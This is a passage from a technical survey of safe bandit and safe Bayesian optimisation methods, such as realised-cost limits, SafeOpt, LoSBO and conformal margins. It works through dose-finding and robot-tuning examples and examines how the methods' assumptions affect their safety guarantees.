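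With a single feature, the vendor can find the threshold by binary search, repeating each comparison often enough to overcome the noise. The confidence region is an interval that halves at each step. If the doctor knew the two reaction probabilities, she could tell them apart with about 87 patients per dose and at most a 0.5 percent chance of error. After ten steps and about 870 patients, she would know the threshold to within a thousandth of the original range, with at most a 5 percent chance of error overall.

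The vendor also has to learn how large the jump is. Mehta and colleagues do this by comparing the cheapest product with gradually less expensive improvements. Their method for one feature has regret of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$, and no method can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$ in general. They also extend it to several features. *Thresholded linear bandits* (Nguyen, 2025) studies a variant with a separate threshold for each feature.

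A vendor only loses money when an offer falls on the wrong side of the threshold, but each such step in the doctor's search would expose 87 patients to a 40 percent risk. If she has to keep every patient's risk below 20 percent, she can never certify a dose higher than those she already knows to be safe, because she can't tell from low doses where the risk will jump.

### Feedback in words

A user who rejects a recommended film might explain, "I wanted something from the 90s". This explanation can be more informative than a yes or no, but a regression can't fit it because it isn't a noisy measurement of an inner product. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, assume a finite list of possible requirements, some of which the user has, and an agent that never sees a numerical utility.

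The TRACE method adds one requirement at a time to a set of accepted ones. Before it accepts a new requirement, it shows the user several results that satisfy the enlarged set. It drops the requirement if any reply contradicts that set. If each test of a wrong requirement has at least a 0.2 probability of producing a contradiction, the requirement passes 20 tests with a probability of at most about 1 percent.

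Eventually, with high probability, any result that meets the accepted requirements also meets all of the user's real ones. If replies only reveal contradictions, the number of candidates TRACE may have to test grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, $H$. If a reply also names a missing requirement with probability at least $p_{\text{ext}}$, the number is of order $K / p_{\text{ext}}$, where $K$ is the number of real requirements. This second bound assumes that the agent never extracts a false requirement from a reply, and that every candidate that isn't a real requirement rules out all the best results.

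Li and colleagues increased the list from 9 to 60 candidates in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three real requirements. Without named requirements, the success rate fell from 100 to 74 percent, and the average number of candidates tested rose from 9 to 51. With named requirements, the success rate stayed at 99 percent or more, and the number tested rose only from 4 to 18.

Testing helps most when the agent misreads replies. On a film recommendation task, Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones. TRACE succeeded in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the best method that accepted requirements immediately. However, TRACE needs a reliable way to recognise contradictions. When a language model did this instead of fixed rules, the version without named requirements found a suitable result at any point in only 21 percent of runs,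 down from 57 percent.

The guarantee covers only the final result. While learning, TRACE shows the user results that may break requirements it has not yet discovered. That is harmless for film recommendations but would not satisfy a hard constraint.

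## Limits on the cost that occurs rather than its average

A certificate that the expected cost is below a limit can be correct even when many individual patients exceed that limit. Suppose a treatment has an expected toxicity of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, and toxicity varies between patients with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2. The limit is half a standard deviation above the average, so about 31 percent of patients exceed it. More data would not change this, because the same share would exceed the limit even if the doctor knew the expected toxicity exactly.

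Ranking treatments by average toxicity can also put them in the wrong order. A second treatment with an expected toxicity of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05 looks worse, but only 16 percent of its patients exceed the limit.

If the noise is only measurement error, a score above the limit is a false alarm and the patient is fine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that false alarms can still be expensive, for instance when they trigger an emergency stop, and proposes doubling the noise margin to avoid them. Below, the noise is instead a real difference in how patients react.

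### Noise that grows with the dose

In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano study an agent that first sees a vector $\phi_t$ describing the patient, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and then chooses a dose $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The cost that occurs is

$$z_t = g(a_t) \left( \langle c^*, \phi_t \rangle + \zeta_t \right) .$$

The agent knows the dose-response curve $g$, which rises from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$. The expected cost is linear in $x_t = g(a_t)\, \phi_t$, as in the earlier cases. But the dose now also multiplies the noise, so a larger dose makes the outcome less predictable. Utility has the same form, with its own parameter and noise.

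The safety requirement is that $z_t \le \gamma$ with probability at least $1 - p$ in each round. To find the doses that meet it, take sub-Gaussian noise of scale $R$, which exceeds a level $m$ with probability at most $e^{-m^2/(2R^2)}$. This equals $p$ at

$$m = R \sqrt{2 \ln (1/p)} .$$

With probability at least $1 - p$, the cost is therefore at most $g(a)\,(\langle c^*, \phi \rangle + m)$, and a dose is safe if

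$$g(a) \le \frac{\gamma}{\langle c^*, \phi \rangle + m} .$$

If the right-hand side is above 1 or the denominator is not positive, every dose is safe. Otherwise, the safe doses form an interval that starts at zero.

Let $g(a) = a$, and suppose a full dose has the same expected toxicity, 0.5, and noise scale, 0.2, as in the first example. With $p = 0.05$, the noise margin $m$ is 0.49, so the largest safe dose is $0.6 / 0.99 \approx 0.61$. A limit on expected toxicity would have allowed the full dose. If the noise did not shrink with the dose, the largest safe dose would be only 0.22, because the full margin would apply at every dose.

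### No baseline except a dose of zero

A dose of zero has a cost of exactly zero in this model, so the agent needs no other baseline, even for the first patient. If $c^*$ has length at most $S$ and $\phi_t$ has length at most $L$, the expected cost of a full dose is at most $SL$, and any dose with $g(a) \le \gamma / (SL + m)$ is safe. For $SL = 1$, the first patient can get 0.40 of a full dose.

This convenience depends on the assumption that all toxicity comes from the drug. Patients who receive no drug may also feel ill. If their scores exceed the limit more often than $p$ allows, even a dose of zero violates the constraint.

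The same assumption makes small doses unusually informative. The agent divides each score by $g(a_t)$ and gets

$$\frac{z_t}{g(a_t)} = \langle c^*, \phi_t \rangle + \zeta_t ,$$

which fits the standard least-squares region with $\phi_t$ in place of $x_t$. (A dose of zero provides no information, so the agent leaves those rounds out.) A patient on a tenth of a dose tells the doctor as much as one on a full dose, so caution does not slow her learning as it did near the baselines of earlier sections. In practice, some measurement error probably stays the same at every dose. An error with a standard deviation of 0.05 becomes 0.5 after division by a dose of 0.1, and small doses are then much less informative.

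### A margin for noise and a margin for ignorance

The algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, replaces the unknown expected cost with the largest value in the confidence region. With estimate $\hat c_t$, design matrix $V_t$ and radius $\beta_t$, it certifies a dose if

$$g(a) \left( \langle \hat c_t, \phi \rangle + \beta_t \lVert \phi \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} + R \sqrt{2 \ln (1/p)} \right) \le \gamma .$$

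The second term in the brackets is a margin for the agent's ignorance of $c^*$, and it shrinks as the agent sees more patients with similar features. The third is a margin for noise, which more patients don't reduce. If the estimate stays at 0.5 while the ignorance margin falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the largest certified dose rises from 0.47 to 0.55. As the ignorance margin shrinks further, the dose can approach 0.61 but not exceed it, because the noise margin remains.

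One can treat the noise margin as a known extra cost of 0.49 per full dose. The test is then the usual worst-case test on expected cost, with one more coefficient that the agent does not have to learn.

The agent is optimistic about utility. If the treatment could help the patient under at least one parameter in the utility region, the agent gives the largest certified dose, and otherwise it gives none.

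The two margins also have separate error probabilities. The region fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run, but $p$ applies to each round. With $p = 0.05$, an average of up to 50 in 1,000 patients may exceed the limit. A doctor who wants at most a 5 percent chance that *any* of the 1,000 exceeds it can set $p = 0.00005$, which raises the noise margin to 0.89 and lowers the largest safe dose from 0.61 to 0.43.

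### Regret against an equally cautious doctor

Dragazis and Pacchiano compare the agent with someone who knows both parameters but has to meet the same limit on the cost that occurs. The regret is of order

$$\left( 1 + \frac{SL}{\gamma} \right) d \sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, if $S$ bounds the length of both parameters.

To see where the limit enters, let $B$ be the sum of the true expected cost and the noise margin, and let $\tilde B \ge B$ be the agent's cautious version of it. When the limit binds in both cases, the agent loses

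$$\frac{\gamma}{B} - \frac{\gamma}{\tilde B} = \frac{\gamma (\tilde B - B)}{B \tilde B} \le \frac{\tilde B - B}{\gamma}$$

in the permitted value of $g(a)$, because $B$ and $\tilde B$ are both at least $\gamma$. The loss is proportional to the ignorance margin, and these margins add up to order $d\sqrt{T}$ over the run.

A stricter limit can reduce the expected reward, even though the permitted probability $p$ does not appear in the regret bound. A patient who gets 0.61 of a dose instead of a full one loses 39 percent of the expected relief. The regret does not include this loss, because the doctor in the comparison gives the same reduced dose.

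### How often the limit was broken

In simulations with random patients and parameters, Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a method that limits only the expected cost, as Pacchiano and colleagues do. They ran each setting for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds and tried ten limits between 0.1 and 1.

| Limit | Rounds above the limit, realised-cost method | Rounds above the limit, expected-cost method |
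|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The expected-cost method met its guarantee, which covers only the average cost, so its high rates of breaking the limit do not indicate a fault. These rates probably understate the risk to treated patients, because the treatment is as likely to harm a simulated patient as to help one, and the best dose for those it harms is zero, which cannot break the limit.

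The rate of 0.02 percent is harder to interpret because Dragazis and Pacchiano do not state which $p$ they used. The sub-Gaussian margin is larger than normal noise requires, so with $p = 0.05$ and a known expected cost, only 0.7 percent of patients at the largest safe dose would exceed the limit.

Another experiment used data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, change in voltage as the utility and temperature as the cost. The parameters treated as true came from a linear model fitted to about half of the data, so the experiment tests learning in 2,048 dimensions, not whether the model would keep a real battery below its temperature limit. The paper leaves a thorough study with clinical data to future work.

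### What the agent must know about the tail

The confidence region concerns averages, and an average of many scores is often close to normal even if single scores are not. The noise margin applies to a single score, so the agent has to know how often large deviations occur. The next table shows the largest safe dose in the example for three cases that differ in what the agent knows about the noise. In all three, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the agent knows the expected cost.

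| What the doctor knows about the noise | $p = 5\%$ | $p = 0.005\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| It is normal | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| It is sub-Gaussian with $R = 0.2$ | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Only its standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The last row uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, by which noise exceeds $k$ standard deviations with probability at most $1/(1 + k^2)$. Knowing the standard deviation is therefore nearly enough for a lenient limit but almost useless for a strict one.

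Suppose the doctor assumes sub-Gaussian noise with $R = 0.2$, but the noise follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. With $p = 0.05$, only 1.2 percent of patients exceed the limit, because the margin happens to be generous. With $p = 0.00005$, about 0.23 percent do, 45 times the permitted rate. The chance that at least one of 1,000 patients exceeds the limit is then about 90 percent instead of 5 percent.

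She would struggle to notice this in advance. Even if no patient exceeds a given level, she needs to observe about 60,000 of them to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of exceeding it is below 0.00005.

If $R$ is unknown, Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest using an upper estimate, and refer to the confidence sets of Jun and Kim in *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization* (2024). These sets still require a known upper bound $R_0$ on the true scale $R$, but their radius is of order $\sqrt{d R^2 + R_0^2}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}\, R_0$. For ten dimensions, a true scale of 0.2 and an upper bound of 1, these expressions are about 1.2 and 3.2. The smaller radius reduces the ignorance margin. But if the doctor has no better bound for a single score than $R_0 = 1$, her noise margin is still five times as large as necessary, and she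 can give only a fifth of a dose.

Methods for heavy-tailed noise have the same limitation, because giving extreme scores less weight in an estimate does not protect the patients who have them. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) lists asset returns, the value of advertising conversions and packet delays as examples of such noise. According to *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025), the usual remedies are to truncate extreme scores or to take the median of several averages, and a newer one is Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight. These methods can estimate $c^*$ well when only a moment of order $1 + \varepsilon$ is bounded, with $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$. Their regret is at least of order $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, which is $\sqrt{T}$ for finite variance and $T^{2/3}$ for $\varepsilon = 1/2$.

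*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) bounds the tail directly by assuming a known upper limit on the probability that the noise exceeds each possible level. Only the upper tail matters, because unusually low toxicity is not harmful.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that the agent can draw samples of the noise, and uses the largest one as the bound. With 135 samples, the doctor could be 99.9 percent confident that a new patient's noise has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the margin. To lower that chance to 0.005 percent, she would need about 138,000 samples. In one of the paper's simulations, with heavy-tailed noise that depended on the chosen setting, a standard method broke the safety limit and the paper's method did not. However, the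 standard method used a noise scale of 0.00001, far below the real one for most settings, so the simulation is weak evidence about the effect of the tail alone.

Underestimating the noise can also reduce utility. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that very large regret becomes much more likely if the variance is even slightly larger than a finely tuned algorithm assumes.

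### Limits over a run of rounds

Some harms build up over several days, so a doctor who treats one patient daily may want to limit the total dose in any week. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, require every block of $w$ consecutive strategies to lie in a given set:

$$(x_{t-w+1}, \ldots, x_t) \in \mathcal{W} \quad \text{for all } t \ge w .$$

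The agent knows $\mathcal{W}$ and observes only a noisy utility score after each round. It can check every block in advance, so it never breaks the limit, regardless of the noise. It needs a confidence region only for the utility parameter.

Suppose the total dose over any seven days may be at most 3.5 units, with at most one unit a day. If relief is proportional to the dose, a constant half unit a day is the best plan for any whole number of weeks. Hosseini and colleagues prove this more generally for convex sets in which a permitted block stays permitted when its first strategy is moved to the end. All rotations of the block are then permitted, and so is their average, a constant plan with the same total utility. If the last week is incomplete, a varying plan can do slightly better. Over eight days, the doctor can give a full unit on the first and last days and 2.5 units in between, which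 totals 4.5 units instead of 4.

Learning requires the agent to change its plan, and the limit may prevent this. If all strategies in a block had to be equal, the agent could never leave its first choice, and its regret would grow linearly whenever that choice was wrong. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can move between any two constant plans in at most $\tau$ rounds. For a limit on the total dose, $\tau = w - 1$, or six days in the example. If the limit applies to changes in the dose, $\tau$ can be much larger. With doses between 0 and 1, a maximum change of 0.1 and $w = 7$, their bound on $\tau$ is 65 days.

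Their algorithm chooses the constant plan with the highest optimistic utility and keeps it until the determinant of the design matrix has doubled. This happens only about $d \log T$ times, so the regret is of order

$$d \sqrt{T} + \tau d + w$$

up to logarithmic factors. Regret proportional to $\tau$ is unavoidable in some problems, but it is open whether the factor $d$ in the second term is.

If the order of the strategies matters, a constant plan may be a poor choice. For example, when a full dose is allowed only after two days without treatment, the doctor has to plan around the rest days. The agent then treats its last $w - 1$ strategies as a state and plans the remaining rounds by working backwards from the end. The regret has the same form, with $\tau$ replaced by the largest number of rounds needed to get from any usable history to any other. The planning can be slow. With ten possible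 doses and a one-week window, each planned round takes on the order of ten million steps.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this planner on recommendations to 100 users of a video platform, with limits on how often a category could appear in any window. Over 5,000 rounds, the planner averaged a reward of 0.484 with no violations, while a method that ignored the limits averaged 0.498 with about 4,200 violations. A simpler method that picked the best permitted category in each round averaged 0.488, also without violations. The planner's advantage was that it needed only 57 policy updates instead of 5,000.

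These results do not apply directly to a limit on toxicity, because the agent does not know in advance how toxic a dose will be. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) studies a harder problem, in which an adversary chooses the loss and the constraint in each round and the agent sees only noisy values. It measures violations in single rounds, over windows of rounds and over the whole run.

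With the doctor's linear model, a limit on the cost that occurs is easier to meet over a window of several days, because good days offset bad ones. The noise in a total over $w$ days has scale $R\sqrt{w}$, so the noise margin per day shrinks from $m$ to $m/\sqrt{w}$. If the average toxicity over a window may be at most 0.6 and $p = 0.05$ for each window, the largest constant dose rises from 0.61 for a single day to 0.88 for a week, and to a full dose for 24 days. The margin for ignorance does not shrink in this way, because an error in the estimated toxicity is the same every day.

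## Nonlinear costs and the tuning of robots

Engineers who tune a robot by trial and error face a harder version of the doctor's problem. The controller of a small drone may have two gains, numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and its speed. The drone drifts if the corrections are too weak and may oscillate and crash if they are too strong. Its performance therefore rises and then falls as the gains increase, and is not a linear function of them. An engineer can measure the performance $f(x)$ of a setting $x$ only by flying the drone, and performance must stay above a floor $h$ on every flight. The strategies are now controller settings, and the cost of a setting $x$ is $-f(x)$.

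### A linear model with infinitely many features

The doctor could account for an interaction between her drugs by adding the product of the doses to each vector. The same method works for other nonlinear functions if the agent adds enough terms, called features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features of setting $x$, and assume that the performance is $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$ for an unknown vector $w$. The performance is then linear in $w$, although it is not linear in $x$.

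The list can even be infinite. For a single gain $x$, take the features

$$e^{-x^2/(2\ell^2)}\, \frac{(x/\ell)^n}{\sqrt{n!}}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The inner product of two such lists has a simple form, known as the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = e^{-(x - x')^2/(2\ell^2)} .$$

It equals 1 for identical settings and is close to 0 for settings several length scales $\ell$ apart.

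Ridge regression needs only these inner products, so the agent never has to write down the features. After $t$ tests with results $y_t$, let $K_t$ be the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings and $k_t(x)$ the list of kernel values between them and $x$. The prediction at $x$ and its width are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x) .$$

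The width $\sigma_t(x)$ equals $\sqrt{\lambda}\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$, where $V_t$ is the design matrix of the feature lists. It therefore serves the same purpose as the norm in the linear safety test.

The same formulas give the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, once the agent has updated it with the test results. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, use the process only as a tool and treat $f$ as fixed and unknown. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the prediction $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ is off by at most the width $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ times the radius

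$$B + R \sqrt{2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\gamma_{t-1} + 2}$$

for all settings and all rounds. The number $B$ is an assumed bound on the norm of $f$, which is the length of the shortest $w$ that produces $f$. It corresponds to the bound $S$ in the linear case. The maximum information gain $\gamma_t$ replaces the logarithm of the determinant. It grows like $d \ln t$ for a linear kernel and at most like $(\ln t)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential one.

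*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that an older result in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis gives a smaller radius, which the agent can compute from its data:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{\det(I + K_t/\lambda)^{1/2}}{\delta}} .$$

This is the linear radius divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, with $B$ in place of $S$.

The assumed norm $B$ can matter far more than the noise. Suppose an engineer tunes one gain, with $\ell = 0.1$, $R = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a performance floor of 0. She tests a gain of 0.5 and measures a performance of 1. If she assumes $B = 2$, the radius is 2.33, and she can certify gains up to about 0.04 away from 0.5. With $B = 4$, she can go only 0.02 away. With $B = 10$, the margin is so large that she cannot certify even the tested gain. Repeating the test would help a little, but would never let her certify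 a gain more than about 0.01 away.

### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and most later methods for safe tuning build on it. The engineer supplies a starting set of safe settings and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the performance can change per unit of distance between settings. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It computes the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ for every setting and intersects it with the earlier intervals, which gives a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$.
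2. It certifies every setting $x'$ that lies close enough to an already certified setting $x$, meaning that $l(x) - L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \ge h$.
3. It lists the *expanders*, the certified settings that might enlarge the certified set. A setting $x$ qualifies if $u(x) - L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \ge h$ for some uncertified $x'$.
4. It lists the *maximisers*, the certified settings that might be best. Their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound of any certified setting.
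5. It tests the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

In the example with $B = 2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies a Lipschitz constant of at most $B/\ell = 20$. After the first test, the interval at 0.5 runs from 0.76 to 1.22. SafeOpt therefore certifies gains within $0.76/20 \approx 0.038$ of 0.5. The gain 0.5 is also an expander, because a performance of 1.22 would certify gains up to 0.061 away. All certified gains are still maximisers. The interval is widest at the edge of the certified set, where it runs from about 0.04 to 1.80, so SafeOpt next tests a gain of about 0.462 or 0.538.

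If $B$, $L$ and the other constants are correct, with high probability SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints, so performance and safety can be separate measurements.

SafeOpt may waste tests on the boundary of the certified set even when the best setting lies well inside it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, avoid this with GoOSE. Besides the certified set, GoOSE keeps a larger set of settings that might still prove safe. An ordinary optimiser, which does not account for safety, suggests a setting from this larger set. If the suggestion is already certified, the agent tests it. Otherwise GoOSE tests certified settings chosen to show whether the suggestion is safe, and drops the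 suggestion if the agent could not certify it even after measuring the constraint to a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

The agent therefore explores the boundary only where the optimiser selects points beyond it. In the worst case GoOSE may still have to explore the whole boundary, and its guarantee is then the same as that of earlier methods. Turchetta and colleagues report that it needed significantly less data in their experiments. They also apply it to problems in which one decision limits the next, such as a robot moving across terrain. A place then counts as safe only if the robot can reach it safely and get back.

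### Tests on real robots

Most of the evidence for the linear methods comes from simulations, whereas engineers have used SafeOpt and its successors on hardware. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the two controller gains for moving a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 one metre sideways. Each test lasted five seconds, and the score combined the drone's errors with the size of its control inputs. Some of the 10,000 combinations of gains would certainly have crashed the drone. An ordinary optimiser would have started with one of these, because the model was most uncertain there.

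The drone started with stable but poor gains. In 30 tests, its performance never fell below the floor, which is a stricter requirement than not crashing. The floor depended on the initial controller's score and was meant to lie a little below it, since otherwise no neighbouring gains could pass. The printed formula puts it slightly above, which looks like a slip. The final controller responded quickly and smoothly, although Berkenkamp and colleagues don't quantify the improvement.

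The result shows that the method can work on a real machine, but 30 tests give little evidence about small risks. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of falling below the floor, about one in five series of 30 tests would still have no violation. The theory did not support the certificate either, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set the radius to 2 by hand. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant because they regarded it as one more parameter to tune, and certified settings directly from their confidence intervals.

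SafeOpt can reach only settings connected to its starting point. A robot arm may also have a better group of safe settings, separated from the first by unsafe ones. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, found such separate regions when tuning a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Their method first explores the region around the starting point as SafeOpt does, recording the states the arm passes through and the settings that kept it safe from there. It then tries settings outside the certified set. If the arm is about to become unsafe, the method switches to recorded settings that are safe from the current state.

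Switching settings during a run relaxes the certificate for a setting while keeping one for the whole run. A doctor cannot make such a switch once a patient has swallowed a dose. The method requires frequent measurements of the arm's state and a known limit on how far the arm can move between measurements. It works only for constraints on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. If the constraint limited a total, such as accumulated heat, the arm could stay within the limit both before and after the switch but exceed it over the whole run.

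Sukhija and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on the arm, and report that it performed considerably better than SafeOpt. Their guarantee again assumes known bounds on the norm and the Lipschitz constant.

### What happens when the norm bound is a guess

The main objection to these methods is that nobody knows how to find a valid $B$. Measurements can show that a proposed bound is too small. In the engineer's model, suppose exact measurements show a performance of 1 at one gain and 0.5 at another gain 0.02 away. Every function that fits both results has a norm of at least 2.6, so $B = 2$ is too small. But no finite set of results can show that a bound such as $B = 3$ is large enough, because the function may have a narrow dip between the tested gains.

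Prior knowledge does not help much either. For many kernels, the norm is high for functions that oscillate rapidly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers cannot currently turn their usual knowledge of a machine into an upper bound on the norm. They conclude that SafeOpt and similar methods cannot ensure safety in practice as long as those methods depend on such a bound.

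Engineers have usually set the whole radius by hand, often to 2, 3 or 4, partly because the early theory gave enormous values. The radius in the original analysis includes the term $300\, \gamma_{t-1} \ln^3(t/\delta)$ under a square root. With $\gamma_{t-1} = 2$, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 300, which would prevent any exploration. But since a valid radius is always larger than $B$, the theory supports a radius of 2 only if the norm is below 2.

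*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests what this does to the guarantee. The experiments use 100 random functions of one variable with a norm of exactly 10. The first experiment tested the region alone. For each function, the researchers generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether a region with radius 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed in 27 percent of cases, and the failure rate varied widely between functions. Some of these failures may matter little for safety. According to the description, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the region. Far from any data, the region runs from $-2$ to 2, but a function with norm 10 can go well beyond that.

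The second experiment is more informative because it counts unsafe tests. The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. They set the floor slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. The table's last column gives the recommended setting's height above the floor as a percentage of the best possible height.

| Method | Runs that did not start exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
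|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, radius 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

SafeOpt met its safety guarantee when it was given the correct norm. With a norm bound four times too small, the average violation rate was below the 1 percent the researchers had allowed, but the rate for the worst function was 13 percent, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function. Doubling the correct bound was safe but left two thirds of the runs stuck at the start, so an engineer who doesn't know the norm can't just choose a very large bound.

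The functions were deliberately difficult for the hand-set radius, since their norm was five times what a radius of 2 could cover. It is unknown whether real robots are as difficult, though the successful drone tests suggest that some are not. When a constraint must never be violated, engineers cannot find out by trying several radii, because the unsafe flights would happen during the trials. A poorly chosen kernel can also cause violations. They occurred even with the correct norm when the researchers made the assumed length scale four times too long.

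### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO, the last method in the table, replaces the safety test of SafeOpt and leaves the rest unchanged. It assumes a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a test of setting $x$ with result $y$, it certifies every $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \ge h .$$

The proof is that the true performance at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can fall by at most $L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$ between $x$ and $x'$. If both constants are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process now only helps choose which certified setting to test, so the engineer can adjust its radius and kernel without affecting safety.

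In the engineer's example, with $L = 20$ and $E = 0.01$, a result of 1 certifies gains up to 0.0495 away, slightly farther than under the norm bound. The Lipschitz assumption is also weaker, since the norm bound $B = 2$ already implies $L = 20$ for this kernel. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can often derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, and that control engineers are used to such bounds.

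The comparison in the table favours LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers set $L$ to the steepest slope of each true function plus 10 percent, which no engineer could do with a real machine. An understated $L$ would invalidate the certificate just as an understated $B$ does. LoSBO also needs noise that never exceeds $E$, which rules out normally distributed noise. No proof shows that it explores enough, and the researchers suspect that it can fail to do so in unusual cases, though they did not encounter one.

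SafeOpt and LoSBO also work on a grid of settings. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, but seven give 100 trillion. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. Its certified set is a union of balls around the tested settings, and it searches each ball with a standard optimiser. CoLSAFE, from *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), keeps a Lipschitz constant but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby results. Its test case is a Franka arm that has to reach a point without hitting an obstacle.

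*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) seems to respond to LoSBO, since it discusses a SafeOpt-like algorithm that relies on bounds for the noise and the Lipschitz constant. It argues that these bounds are also unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Its own algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm and comes with a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also works without a known norm bound. Data alone can only show that an assumed norm bound is too small, so a safety proof without a known bound needs some further assumption about the function. Both approaches therefore rely on assumptions, but a Lipschitz bound has the advantage that it limits the function's slope, and an engineer can say what that limit means for her machine.

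### Controlling the rate of violations

An agent that may occasionally break the limit can set the radius based on its past violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on an earlier method that does this. The agent chooses an acceptable violation rate $\alpha$ and keeps an index that rises after each violation and falls slowly otherwise. An index of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.67, and an index of 0.95 gives 1.96. The radius grows without bound as the index approaches 1, so the agent has to fall back on settings it knows to be safe. The method needs no norm bound, but the agent learns that its radius is too small only by breaking the limit.

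Avery and colleagues add a constraint whose value the agent never observes. For example, a new drug may have to be at most $\omega$ worse than standard care for the same patient, but the agent can't observe how a patient who gets the new drug would have done on standard care. The agent therefore predicts that outcome from past patients and adds a margin, which it calculates by conformal prediction. Suppose 99 past patients on standard care were held out when the prediction was fitted. The agent subtracts each patient's predicted outcome from the actual one and uses the 95th smallest difference as its margin. For a new patient from the same population, the outcome under standard care is then at most the prediction plus the margin with probability at least 95 percent.

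If the predicted relief is 3 points, the margin is 0.8 and $\omega = 1$, the new drug must provide at least 2.8 points. The remaining 5 percent risk counts towards the permitted violations, so the agent must aim for a rate somewhat below $\alpha$. When the new patients are older than the past ones, the agent gives more weight to older patients in the past data. In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, the method kept violations within the chosen rate.

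Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use no confidence region. Their agent picks one of $K$ finished controllers before each run, rather than tuning one, after observing conditions such as the payload or the weather. Any regression method, including a neural network, can predict the loss and cost, provided its total prediction error stays small and it can represent the true loss and cost functions.

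The agent adds the predicted cost to the predicted loss, multiplied by a weight. It uses the smallest weight that brings the expected predicted cost within the limit, and a weight of zero if the limit does not bind. The controller with the lowest combined score is the favourite, and each other controller gets a probability of

$$\frac{1}{K + \gamma_{\mathrm{lr}} \cdot \text{gap}} ,$$

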